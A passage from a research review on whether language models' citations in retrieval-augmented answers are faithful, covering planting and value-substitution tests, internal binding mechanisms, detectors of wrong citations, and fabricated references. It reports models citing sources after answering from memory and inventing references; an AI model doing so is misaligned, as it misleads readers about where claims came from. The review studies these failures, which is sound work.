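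A citation must therefore be correct to be faithful, but being correct is not enough. A citation is *post-rationalised* if the model produced the claim without using the cited source.

In one of their examples, a user asks for the capital of Germany. Document 1 says that the capital is Berlin, and document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers, "The capital of Germany is Berlin (document 1)." The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from document 1. If the model instead produced "Berlin" from parametric memory and then found that document 1 matched, the citation is correct but unfaithful. The reader sees the same sentence and citation either way. A citation to document 2, which only contains the word "Berlin", would be neither correct nor faithful.

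Citations that a system adds after writing the answer are unfaithful by design, while those that a model writes along with its answer may or may not be faithful. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found that in one small model the decision to cite can run in parallel with producing the answer.

Causal influence is hard to define when the model could have answered from either the documents or what it learned in training. Deleting document 1 might leave the answer unchanged, which suggests that the document had no influence, yet changing "Berlin" to "Bonn" in it might change the answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is somewhat abstract and derive two testable requirements from it. If someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, the model should change its answer or reach it in a different way. If someone adds an irrelevant document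 and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too.

### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues tested the requirement about irrelevant documents by planting some of the model's own words in a passage that didn't support the claim. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from a set of retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words from a cited statement in the answer and add them to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for that statement.
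3. The model answers the same question again. The passages it originally cited are still in its context window.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for the same statement.

The planted words may lead a model to cite the altered passage if it chooses citations by matching words, but they should have no effect if it chooses them by content.

The researchers ran the test on Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real user queries with answers in Wikipedia, and the model received five passages for each question. The rate depended heavily on where they planted the words.

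| Passage that received the words | Cases where the original statement reappeared | Cases where the model cited the altered passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A random passage from another question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

In one case, the question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited documents 1 and 2. When the researchers added the actor's name to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model also cited that passage.

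Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but their experiment can't support a claim that strong. The 57% is the share of planted passages that the model cited under the most favourable of three conditions, and it doesn't measure how many of the model's ordinary citations were unfaithful. Command-R+ cited three documents per statement on average, so it could cite a planted passage without dropping a faithful citation. It cited the Nixon passage alongside documents 1 and 2, and those two citations may have been faithful.

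The percentages also leave out the 30–37% of cases in which the original statement did not reappear. The model is known to have cited the altered passage for the same statement in 39% of all 702 attempts in the middle row of the table.

The 2025 paper adds a check missing from the 2024 preprint, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. Citing an altered passage could be faithful if the passage actually contained the claim, so the researchers took the cases where the model had cited one and gave the model only that passage. In the condition with the 57% rate, it reproduced the statement in 57 of 273 cases (21%), compared with 111 (41%) when it had only the documents it originally cited. This suggests that most altered passages did not contain the claim. But 41% is low for documents that supposedly supplied the answer, so the check is noisy.

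### A reproduction with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the planting test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. They copied the longest run of four words, counted by letters, from each cited sentence into a retrieved passage that the answer hadn't cited. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so a planted passage could only gain a citation by displacing the original.

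When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

Their main improvement was a control. Editing a passage can change a model's citations for reasons unrelated to the planted words, so they ran the same context without those words and subtracted the result:

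attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

In the main version of the test, the second term is zero by construction. Removing the four words restores the original context, and because the model always chose the most probable next token, it repeats its original answer, which didn't cite that passage. When they replaced a passage with one from another question, they had to measure the control, and the model cited the replacement passage without any planted words in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

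The control made a large difference when the researchers planted words in passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. They counted a citation anywhere in the new answer, and the rate without the planted words was 100% because they had selected passages that were already cited. The rate of 79–90% with the planted words therefore doesn't by itself show severe post-rationalisation. Wallat and colleagues counted only citations for the selected statement, so this problem doesn't explain their 55%.

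In the main version, the attributable rate was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three datasets are based on Wikipedia, while RAGTruth uses web text and produced longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan could not tell which difference lowered RAGTruth's rate. Their summary figure of roughly one in seven for Wikipedia questions fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI was one in eleven.

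They also tested whether training a model to answer correctly makes its citations more faithful. Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search are search agents that other researchers trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers and, for R-Search, steps in the search as well. Across the four datasets, the agents' rates differed from the original model's by between −1.6 and +4.3 percentage points. The only statistically significant change was for the worse, from 2.9% for the original model to 5.9% for R-Search on RAGTruth.

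None of these rewards depended on which passage the model cited, so the lack of improvement is unsurprising. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, so there may be smaller benefits. Khan and Bhuyan gave every agent the same five passages and didn't let it search, so the experiment doesn't show whether citations improve when agents choose their own evidence.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a citation may move for another reason. Once the words "Heath Ledger plays the" are in the cartoon summary, a model that cites the summary might be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check a sample of cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits. The model may also have read Ledger's name in the passage about him both times and attached the wrong marker on the second run, so a moved citation does not show that the answer came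 from parametric memory.

### The value-substitution test

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested where the answer itself came from. They chose a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They then replaced it with a false value throughout the passages and asked the question again. They classified the claim as coming from the context if the model gave the false value, and from parametric memory if it repeated the original. They discarded cases where the answer gave neither value, and most cases where it gave both.

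When the altered passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, a model still wrote 1977 and cited three of them. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, it wrote that Apple released the phone on June 29, 1967. The iPhone answer followed its source and is still absurd, so a claim with a faithful citation can be false.

Abbas and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model on questions with Wikipedia passages.

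| Model | Claims classified | From parametric memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 498 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 417 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 456 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 426 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 420 | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 446 | 15.7% |

The rate generally rose with model size in the Qwen family, but it was higher in the Llama model than in a Qwen model almost twice its size. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89–100% of the claims from parametric memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages, so readers couldn't tell from the presence of a citation whether a claim came from memory.

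The rates rose with the size of the date change. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model kept its original answer in 4.6% of cases when the researchers changed the dates by 2–5 years, 8.2% for the default change of 18–40 years, and 16.3% for 120–200 years. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the three rates were 8.5%, 13.3% and 17.6%. Rejecting an impossible date may be reasonable, so Abbas and colleagues say the test partly measures resistance to contradictory evidence. They consider the smallest changes the best approximation to a test of where claims come from.

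The largest Qwen model sometimes flagged the edits. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the planted year, 2029, but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. In about a quarter of the model's records, the output gave both the planted value and the original, and included an objection to the source. Abbas and colleagues counted these claims as coming from the context. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

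In an early version of the test, Abbas and colleagues edited the text of the passages but not their titles, so a passage called "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029. A model that answered "2016" might have read the title, but the test would have classified the answer as coming from memory. After they corrected the titles and excluded questions that contained the original value, the rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

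### Why checking for support did not find these claims

Abbas and colleagues also tried to use four entailment models to identify the claims that came from parametric memory. They measured the probability that an entailment model gives a randomly chosen claim from memory a lower support score than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. The average across the four entailment models and six language models was 0.53, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

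They attribute this to post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and then picks a source that agrees with it, so the source does support the claim. That is a good reason to expect support checks to fail in ordinary use, but it can't explain this experiment, because the researchers had removed the original value from every passage and the cited sources contradicted the claims made from memory. An accurate checker should have rejected the claim that *Smokey and the Bandit* came out in 1977 when the cited passages gave the year as 1952. The experiment therefore shows that these checkers missed contradictions in dates, but not that a stronger LLM judge would miss them too.

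A better signal came from comparing the probabilities the model gave to the disputed value with and without the passages, which averaged 0.79 on the same scale. It was still too weak for practical use, because at best only 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory. The signal mostly reflects what the model could have answered unaided, and a model often follows its sources even when it could have answered without them. Without any passages, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the original value for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of them.

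### Three sets of figures that measure different things

The studies changed different parts of the input and counted different outcomes, so their results (57%, about 15%, and lower) are not directly comparable.

| | Wallat and colleagues | Khan and Bhuyan | Abbas and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change to the passages | Added words from the answer to one passage | Added four words from the answer to one passage | Replaced a value in every passage that contained it |
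| Outcome counted | The model cites the altered passage | The model cites the altered passage | The model repeats the original value |
| Cases in the denominator | Those where the original statement reappeared | All eligible cited sentences | Those classified as coming from memory or context |
| Citations allowed | Several per statement | One per sentence | Several per sentence |
| Result | 12–57% | 2.9–14.8% | 1.2–15.7% |

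Planting tests and value substitution can give opposite results for the same model. A hypothetical model that takes every answer from the passages but chooses its citations by matching words could fail every planting test and still have a rate of 0% on value substitution. Another that answers everything from parametric memory, then reads the passages carefully to find one that agrees, would pass every planting test and have a rate of 100% on value substitution.

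Even the two planting studies are hard to compare because they used different models, citation formats and denominators, so the fall from 57% to 14.0% on Natural Questions is not evidence that models improved between 2024 and 2026. All the models tested are also far behind today's best systems, so none of the figures can serve as a current error rate. The experiments do show that word matching can determine a citation, and that models can cite passages for claims that those passages did not produce.

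### Do unfaithful citations mislead readers?

Wallat and colleagues argue that unfaithful citations create misplaced trust. The argument depends on five premises:

1. Readers trust an answer more when it has citations.
2. Readers rarely check them.
3. Readers take a citation to mean that the claim came from the cited source.
4. A post-rationalised citation makes that belief false.
5. The false belief leads readers to trust the claim more than they should.

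Experimental evidence supports the premises about trust and checking. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked 303 people to put their own questions to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were relevant web pages, and for others they were random pages from earlier participants' questions. Even random citations raised trust, although relevant ones raised it more. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), even though hovering over a marker to see the web address counted as a check.

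All the citations in the experiment were also unfaithful. The chatbot wrote each answer before the researchers used Google to find pages for it, so even the relevant pages could not have influenced the text. People therefore place extra trust in answers with unfaithful citations. But no group saw faithful citations, so the experiment can't show whether the unfaithfulness did any harm.

The premise about what readers take a citation to mean has less support. Ding and colleagues asked how much participants trusted an answer, not where they thought it came from. Some readers may treat a citation as a suggestion for further reading, and an unfaithful citation would not deceive them. Wallat and colleagues say the effect of misleading citations on trust still needs testing. The next premise follows from the definition of post-rationalisation if readers do believe that a citation shows where the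 answer came from.

Whether the false belief leads to too much trust depends on how the model found its source. Suppose a source endorses a claim 90% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false, and a reader starts out undecided. If the model consulted one such source and reported its contents, the reader should be 90% confident. Now suppose the model already had its answer and looked through ten independent sources for one that agreed. It would almost certainly find one if the claim were true, but it would also find one 65% of the time if the claim were false (1 − 0.9^10). The reader should then be only about 61% confident:

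1 / (1 + 0.65) ≈ 0.61

In both cases the reader sees one claim with one supporting source. The reader can't tell the cases apart by opening that source, because the answer omits the other nine. Faithful citation doesn't always prevent this problem, since a model can base its answer on a single unrepresentative study and cite that study.

Some evidence suggests that models favour sources that agree with the text they are cited in. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compares the citations that GPT-5.1 produced for 599 places in scientific papers with those of the human authors. With live web search, about 10% of the model's citations contrasted with the text, compared with 33% of the human ones. The 33% is not the usual rate among scientists, because the researchers selected the sample so that a third of the human citations were contrasting. The gap is consistent with a model selecting sources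 that agree, but it doesn't show that the model's claims were fixed before it searched.

### When a supporting source is enough

One objection is that a reader needs only a source that supports the claim. If document 1 confirms that Berlin is the capital of Germany, it hardly matters whether the model used the document. People also write sentences from memory and look up references later.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) provides useful terms for this disagreement. A *corroborative* attribution identifies a source that supports the output, while a *contributive* attribution identifies a source that helped to produce it. Worledge and colleagues apply the second term to training documents, but Abbas and colleagues apply the distinction to retrieved passages. Corroboration doesn't depend on which model wrote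 the output.

For question answering and fact-checking, Worledge and colleagues require only corroboration. That is enough when the reader opens the source and can settle the claim from it alone. A reader can confirm from a trial report how many adults took part, however the model arrived at the number. But if nine other trials found no effect, the report isn't enough to settle whether the drug works. The reader then needs to know how the model chose its evidence, and a faithful citation would show only part of that.

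Some tasks need contributive attribution whatever the reader does. Paying authors for the use of their work is one example, because an author whose document merely agrees with the output is owed nothing. According to Worledge and colleagues, debugging a model and drafting legal documents require both kinds of attribution. A lawyer needs sources showing that a rental contract complies with local law, and also needs to know whether the model borrowed clauses from contracts written for another state.

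The difference also matters when a source turns out to be wrong. Suppose a medical chatbot cites a trial report for a claim about a drug, a journal later retracts the report, and the chatbot's operator removes it from the collection. Removing the report may correct the answer if the chatbot relied on it, but a chatbot that relied on parametric memory can repeat the claim and cite another document that agrees. An operator who assumed the original citation showed where the claim came from would then wrongly conclude that removing the report had solved the problem.

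This disagreement affects how evaluators should score a true claim that a model produced entirely from memory. Under ALCE's rules, the sentence gets a recall of 0 without a citation and 1 with a post-rationalised citation to a supporting passage, so the score rewards unfaithful behaviour. Xu and colleagues argue that such a sentence should not cite the retrieved sources. Wallat and colleagues suggest either omitting the citation or naming "model memory" as the source. Naming the model's memory would correctly identify where the claim came from, but a reader would still need a supporting document to verify it.

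## How a model links claims to the documents in front of it

A model cites a source in two steps. It first places a citation marker or omits one, and if it places one, it then names a document. For example, after the words "the drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points", a model can end the sentence or open a bracket. If it opens a bracket, it has to produce a source number. A mistake in the first step leaves a claim uncited or adds a citation where none belongs, while a mistake in the second attributes the claim to the wrong document.

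Researchers have studied both decisions by looking inside models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called an *activation*, for every token. Two kinds of component change these activations. *Attention heads* move information from earlier tokens to later ones, so they can carry a fact from a document to the sentence being written. *Feed-forward networks* work on one token at a time and seem to supply much of the model's parametric memory.

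### Three ways to find the right item

To name the right document, a model has to keep track of which facts came from which source. Researchers study this ability, called *binding*, with much simpler texts, such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" The model has to link each person to a food, then use the right link to answer. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) credits Feng and Steinhardt (2023) with first suggesting that models give the members of each pair a shared internal tag.

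Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models use three mechanisms to retrieve the answer.

- The *positional* mechanism uses the order of the pairs. Pie is in the second pair, so the model returns the person in the second pair.
- The *lexical* mechanism uses the word in the question. Asked "What does Ann love?", the model looks for the pair that contains "Ann" and returns the other member.
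- The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself. The model stores a pointer to "Ann" at the word "pie". A question about pie retrieves the pointer, which leads back to "Ann".

These models need the reflexive mechanism because they read left to right. When the model processes "Ann", it has not yet reached "pie", so it can't store anything about pie at "Ann".

### The swap experiments

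All three mechanisms normally give the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues had to make their answers differ. To do this, they copied an activation from one run of the model into another, a technique called *activation patching*. If the output changes, the copied activation carried information that the output depends on.

In the first of their two example texts, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea, and the final question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea, and the final question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the second text into the same place in the first. They could tell from the model's new answer what kind of information they had moved.

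| Answer to the first text after the swap | Information that the activation carried |
| --- | --- |
| Jam | The position: Ann was in the second pair, and the second pair in the first text contains jam. |
| Ale | The name: Ann loves ale in the first text. |
| Pie | A pointer to the answer in the second text. |
| Tea | None that affected the answer. |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous, because the swap might have moved the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. To check this, the researchers changed the answer in the second text to "cod", a word missing from the first text. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the activation from the last layer before retrieval, but it did when they copied it from the next layer. The earlier activation therefore held a pointer, which had no target in the first text, and the answer itself appeared only in the next layer.

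With 20 groups of items, the positional mechanism worked well at the beginning and end of the list but poorly in the middle, where it explained only about 20% of the answers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Many other answers matched none of the three mechanisms but fell on groups close to the position that the swap had indicated. In the middle, the model relied more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. The lexical one dominated when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive one when the answer came first.

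Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula for the score that the model gives to the item in group *i*:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the groups indicated by position, name and pointer, and each *w* is a weight fitted to the data. The lexical and reflexive weights also vary with the group. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the name and the pointer each add to the score of only one group. *N* is a bell curve centred on *p*, so position also raises the scores of neighbouring groups. Its width σ is greatest for groups near the middle.

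The width makes a large difference. If σ were 0.5, the next group would get about 14% of the boost given to the correct one. If σ were 2, it would get about 88%. (These widths are invented for illustration.)

The formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to Gemma's actual answer probabilities, on a scale where 1 means identical. A version that used only position to pick out a single group scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 scored by giving every group the same probability.

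These neighbouring errors occurred when the swap made the three mechanisms select different items. Without any interference, Gemma answered about 98% of the questions correctly in one of the study's tests. A blurred positional signal has little effect on accuracy as long as another mechanism selects the right item.

### What this predicts for 20 numbered sources

Citing a source resembles answering one of these questions. Suppose a user supplies documents numbered 1 to 20. Once the model has written "the drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points (source", it has to find the document with that result and return its number. The binding experiments did not involve citations, so applying their findings to citation is an inference.

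If citation works the same way, a model should misassign a claim from source 10 to source 9 or 11 more often than to source 3 or 17. These errors should also be more common for sources in the middle of the list than for sources 1 and 20.

Attribution errors should be most common when the documents resemble each other. If only source 10 mentions strokes, the word "strokes" identifies it. But if sources 9, 10 and 11 all describe trials of the same drug, most of the words in the claim match all three, and the model has to rely more on position or on a detail such as the number of adults in the trial. The layout of the prompt may also matter, because document numbers usually come before the text. This puts the number the model has to retrieve first in its group, where the model relies mostly on the reflexive mechanism.

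Real documents also put far more text between one item and the next. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added up to 500 tokens of filler between groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal became more diffuse. With 10,000 tokens of filler in total, positional information had almost vanished from the first half of the list, apart from the first group. With long documents, errors might therefore be most common in the earlier part of the list instead of the exact middle.

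Testing the prediction requires only the model's citations and a record of the correct ones. If wrong citations were spread evenly over 20 documents, about 10% would go to a neighbour of the correct document. A much higher share would support the prediction, provided the experimenter had shuffled the documents first, since search engines may place similar pages next to each other. The experimenter should also give the documents random labels, because a model that confused the numerals 9 and 10 would otherwise seem to have confused the documents.

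### What citation data show so far

The closest existing test is CiteControl, a benchmark by Buchmann and Gurevych in which 18 models answered questions from about 20 documents each. The benchmark specifies which documents are needed for each answer, so it does not depend on an LLM judge. The table shows the percentage of needed documents that each of five models cited on questions it answered correctly.

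| Model | One document contains the answer | The answer requires 2–4 documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 41.4 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.6 | 54.3 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 98.2 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 99.8 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 87.0 |

Most models almost always named the right document when only one was needed, so confusion between neighbouring documents must be rare when documents average 84 words, as they did here. When an answer required several documents, models often cited too few. They usually found the document containing the final answer but missed those needed for earlier steps. For example, if a question asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a model may cite the report of the coup but omit the document that identifies Kinshasa as the capital. Binding errors do not explain this pattern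 well, because the missing document often doesn't contain the words in the answer.

The main results don't show where in the list the wrongly cited documents were, so they can't confirm or rule out confusion between neighbours.

Several other studies tested whether a document's position affects its chance of being cited. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) ran 252,000 trials on six models with two documents at a time. Relevance and list position had the largest effects on which document the model cited first.

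*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) showed eight real sources in different orders to the small models behind two search products. ChatGPT's model cited a source in 60% of answers when that source came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model cited a source in 57–59% of answers, whatever its position.

A model can also appear to favor higher-ranked documents because the search engine puts better pages first. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, recorded searches by an agent running on GPT-5.4. The agent cited 85.1% of the documents that first appeared at rank 1 and 42.8% of those at rank 5, a gap of 42.3 percentage points. The researchers then swapped the positions of two documents that supported the same fact and kept everything else the same. The higher position raised a document's chance of being cited by only 7.9 points in the main experiment and had no effect in a second one.

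These studies examine which of several sources a model cites, and citing any source that supports the claim is correct. They show that document order can influence which source some models choose, but not that it causes them to cite the wrong one.

*Attribute or Abstain* (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three smaller models on long documents split into numbered segments. In most tasks, citation quality did not clearly depend on where the evidence appeared, which counts against the idea that citations are worst in the middle. The exception was summarizing government reports, where every model cited the beginning too heavily. The result may not carry over to a list of 20 separate search results, because the segments in the study came from coherent documents.

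### Attention and the choice of document

If attention heads carry facts from a document into the answer, they should attend to that document when the model cites it. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *L-CiteEval*, a benchmark with 2,080 questions and contexts of 8,000 to 48,000 tokens. They divided each context into numbered segments and asked models to cite the segments they used.

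The researchers analyzed attention in two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, on two sets of questions that require several documents. At each citation, they found the positions that received the most attention and checked whether these were in the correct segment. They then compared the number of correct segments the model cited with the number identified from its attention. The correlation was above 0.7 in every case.

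This fits the idea that models cite what they attend to, but a correlation of 0.7 accounts for only about half of the variation, and a question with more relevant segments could raise both counts. Tang and colleagues suggest that citations can verify whether a model is responding from its context. That claim is too strong, because an attention head can focus on a document after the model has selected an answer, as with a post-rationalised citation.

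*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) found that when the answer to a question can be copied from the context, a small set of attention heads indicates the source of the answer, without any training for that purpose.

### Deciding whether to cite

The best direct evidence on the first decision comes from van Dort and Heuss, who used activation patching on the open model Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", twice each, once with a document that contained the answer and once with a similarly structured sentence about something else. They instructed the model to cite the document only if it used it, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge.

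After the answer "Kampala", the model could open a bracket for a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured its preference as the difference between its scores for these two tokens. They then copied activations from one run into the other, one location at a time, and calculated how much of the preference each copy restored:

restored share = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

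Suppose the difference is +4 with the relevant document and −6 with the irrelevant one. If copying an activation into the irrelevant run changes the difference to −1, the copy restores 5 of the 10 points, or 50%.

No single component controlled the decision. In the middle layers, copying one component from the relevant run typically restored only 10–30% of the preference, while disrupting certain attention heads removed more than 60% of it. Van Dort and Heuss compare this to a series of conditions that must all hold, so one failure can prevent a citation, but meeting one condition isn't enough to produce it.

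Whether the model cited the document depended largely on matching names. An early layer marked "Uganda" in the document, and the model carried this mark to "Uganda" in the question. The question was identical in both runs, but changing the activation at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The model may cite a document partly because it mentions Uganda, whether or not the answer came from that document.

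The experiment's design may exaggerate the role of names. The irrelevant documents concerned different subjects, so a matching name was enough to tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. If the model still cited it for the capital, name matching would be a serious cause of wrong citations.

Van Dort and Heuss report that the activation at the answer word was not among the most decisive influences on the model's choice of citation. That activation should play a central role if the model cites a document because it used the document to produce the answer. The answer word does have some influence, since they describe some effects at the end of the answer, where signals from earlier layers come together. They did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't say how much that process overlaps with choosing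 a citation.

Strengthening the identified components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with little effect on the answers. Weakening a more strictly selected set of components by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations.

The same components had much less effect on which documents the model cited. On 6,808 questions that required several documents, strengthening the components raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right set from 0.1% to 2.4%. Some correct answers may have gone uncounted because the model wrote "from Document 1" instead of using a marker, but the result suggests that a stronger tendency to cite does not by itself help a model name the right sources.

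Almost all of this evidence comes from one small model given one document at a time. Activation patching shows where relevant information is located, but not the route it takes between components.

### What happens inside a model when a citation is wrong

In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) looked inside two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, for signs of wrong citations in long reports based on up to 15 documents. In one example, a model correctly states that the standard dose of a drug is 100 mg but cites source 2, which says 10 mg, instead of source 1.

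FACTUM calculates four scores when the model writes the source number.

| Score | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Contextual alignment | How closely the activation at the source number matches the average activation of the document text, weighted by attention |
| First-token attention | The share of attention that goes to the first token of the input |
| Parametric force | The size of the change made by the feed-forward network |
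| Pathway alignment | Whether the attention heads and the feed-forward network change the activation in the same direction |

Models often direct a lot of attention to the first token, regardless of its content. Dassen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model is combining information before it cites.

Llama-3.1-70B labeled each citation as correct or wrong, and its agreement with people had a Cohen's kappa of 0.68. Simple classifiers were then trained to predict these labels from the four scores.

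Correct citations had more first-token attention and greater parametric force in both models. That is surprising if wrong citations come from relying too heavily on parametric memory. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model's memory helps confirm what it reads. But parametric force measures only the size of a change, so a high score does not prove that the model recalled the relevant fact.

They also conclude that the signs of a correct citation change with model size. Correct citations had higher pathway alignment in the 3-billion-parameter model, but the best classifier for the larger model associated them with lower alignment. The other two classifiers for the larger model, which used different features, still associated them with higher alignment, so the evidence that the larger model uses a different strategy is weak.

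FACTUM detects wrong citations better than guessing would, but not accurately enough to use alone. With the larger model, it had a 74% chance of ranking a random wrong citation as more suspicious than a random correct one. It caught 69% of the wrong citations, but only 33% of the citations it flagged were wrong. At those rates, checking all 572 citations from this model would flag about 220, including about 147 correct ones.

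Dassen and colleagues report an improvement of up to 37.5% over ReDeEP, an earlier method that also uses a model's internal signals. That figure comes from using both methods with the classifier on which ReDeEP performed worst. The improvement over ReDeEP's best result on the same model is about 20%. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its words, with no trained classifier, reached 67%.

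FACTUM counts a citation as wrong whenever the cited source doesn't support the claim, so its scores don't distinguish claims assigned to the wrong source from invented ones. The study found correlations between the model's internal signals and wrong citations, but it did not alter those signals, so it does not show that they cause the errors.

### Do these findings apply to the largest models?

The evidence is strongest for binding, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same overall pattern in nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine models completed two of the tasks, and two completed all ten. But the positional mechanism was more effective in larger Qwen models, so larger models may confuse neighbouring items less often.

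Training can also change how binding works. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) found that models trained only on text matched colours to shapes by position, while models also trained on images moved the colour information itself. Many leading commercial models can process images, so they may depend less on position than the text-only models in these experiments. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found that Gemma and Llama models update links through a similar mechanism but store the information differently. A detector built for one model family might therefore fail on another.

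In *L-CiteEval*, the effect of model size on citation quality depended on the task. Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters had almost the same citation score for questions about conversations, 53.5 and 53.2 out of 100, but scored 19.2 and 63.7 when they had to find and count scattered facts. An error rate from a small model therefore can't simply be scaled down to estimate that of a larger one.

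When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, its context window contains both the documents and its own notes about them by the time it adds a citation. It could copy "source 7" from its notes without using the document again, and so repeat an error in the notes. Buchmann and Gurevych found that attention was a poorer guide to the right source when it could fall on the reasoning text, which is consistent with such copying.

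Outside researchers can't repeat the patching experiments on closed commercial models because they can't access the activations. They can still test the models' behaviour by shuffling documents, changing labels or adding a document that mentions a name from the question but does not answer it.

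## Why sources recalled from training are often wrong

A model with no documents in its context window can rely only on its parametric memory. It can often state a fact correctly without being able to name a document that contains it.

Much of the error comes from how models are trained. A model learns to predict the next token, and it can predict "Berlin" after "the capital of Germany is" without any record of which page the sentence came from. The same fact may also appear on thousands of pages, so there may be no single source to remember. And a fact seldom appears next to the details that identify its source. A paper may report a trial's result several pages after the title and author list, while a news story about the trial may mention only "a new study". *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that the training examples with the most influence on an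 answer need not contain the fact it states.

Huang and colleagues also report that GPT-4.1 scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy on questions about scientific papers, but none of its citations named the right paper. These results somewhat exaggerate the gap between its recall of facts and its recall of sources, because GPT-4.1 graded the answers itself and only the paper behind each question counted as a correct citation. On questions based on Wikipedia, where an article's title is usually the name of its subject, 23% of GPT-4.1's citations supported their claims.

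### How often models got references wrong in 2026

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published papers. They asked 26 models to supply the missing reference without web search, then searched four bibliographic databases for each title the models gave. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched no paper.

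The five models that came out in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their responses and got every checked detail right in 31.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with every detail right in 54.6% of its responses, compared with 48.1% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time and fabricated 21.3% of the references it did give. Declining is the right response when a model can't recall a source, but only two of the 26 models did it often. Niimi (2025) suggests in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* that training on human feedback discourages declining by rewarding confident answers over "I don't know".

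Many of the other references named a real paper but got its details wrong. Among references with a real title and a working identifier, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. Typically, the first author was correct and the model had invented the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers almost as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but named their authors correctly in 28.7% of cases, compared with 78.7% for Opus.

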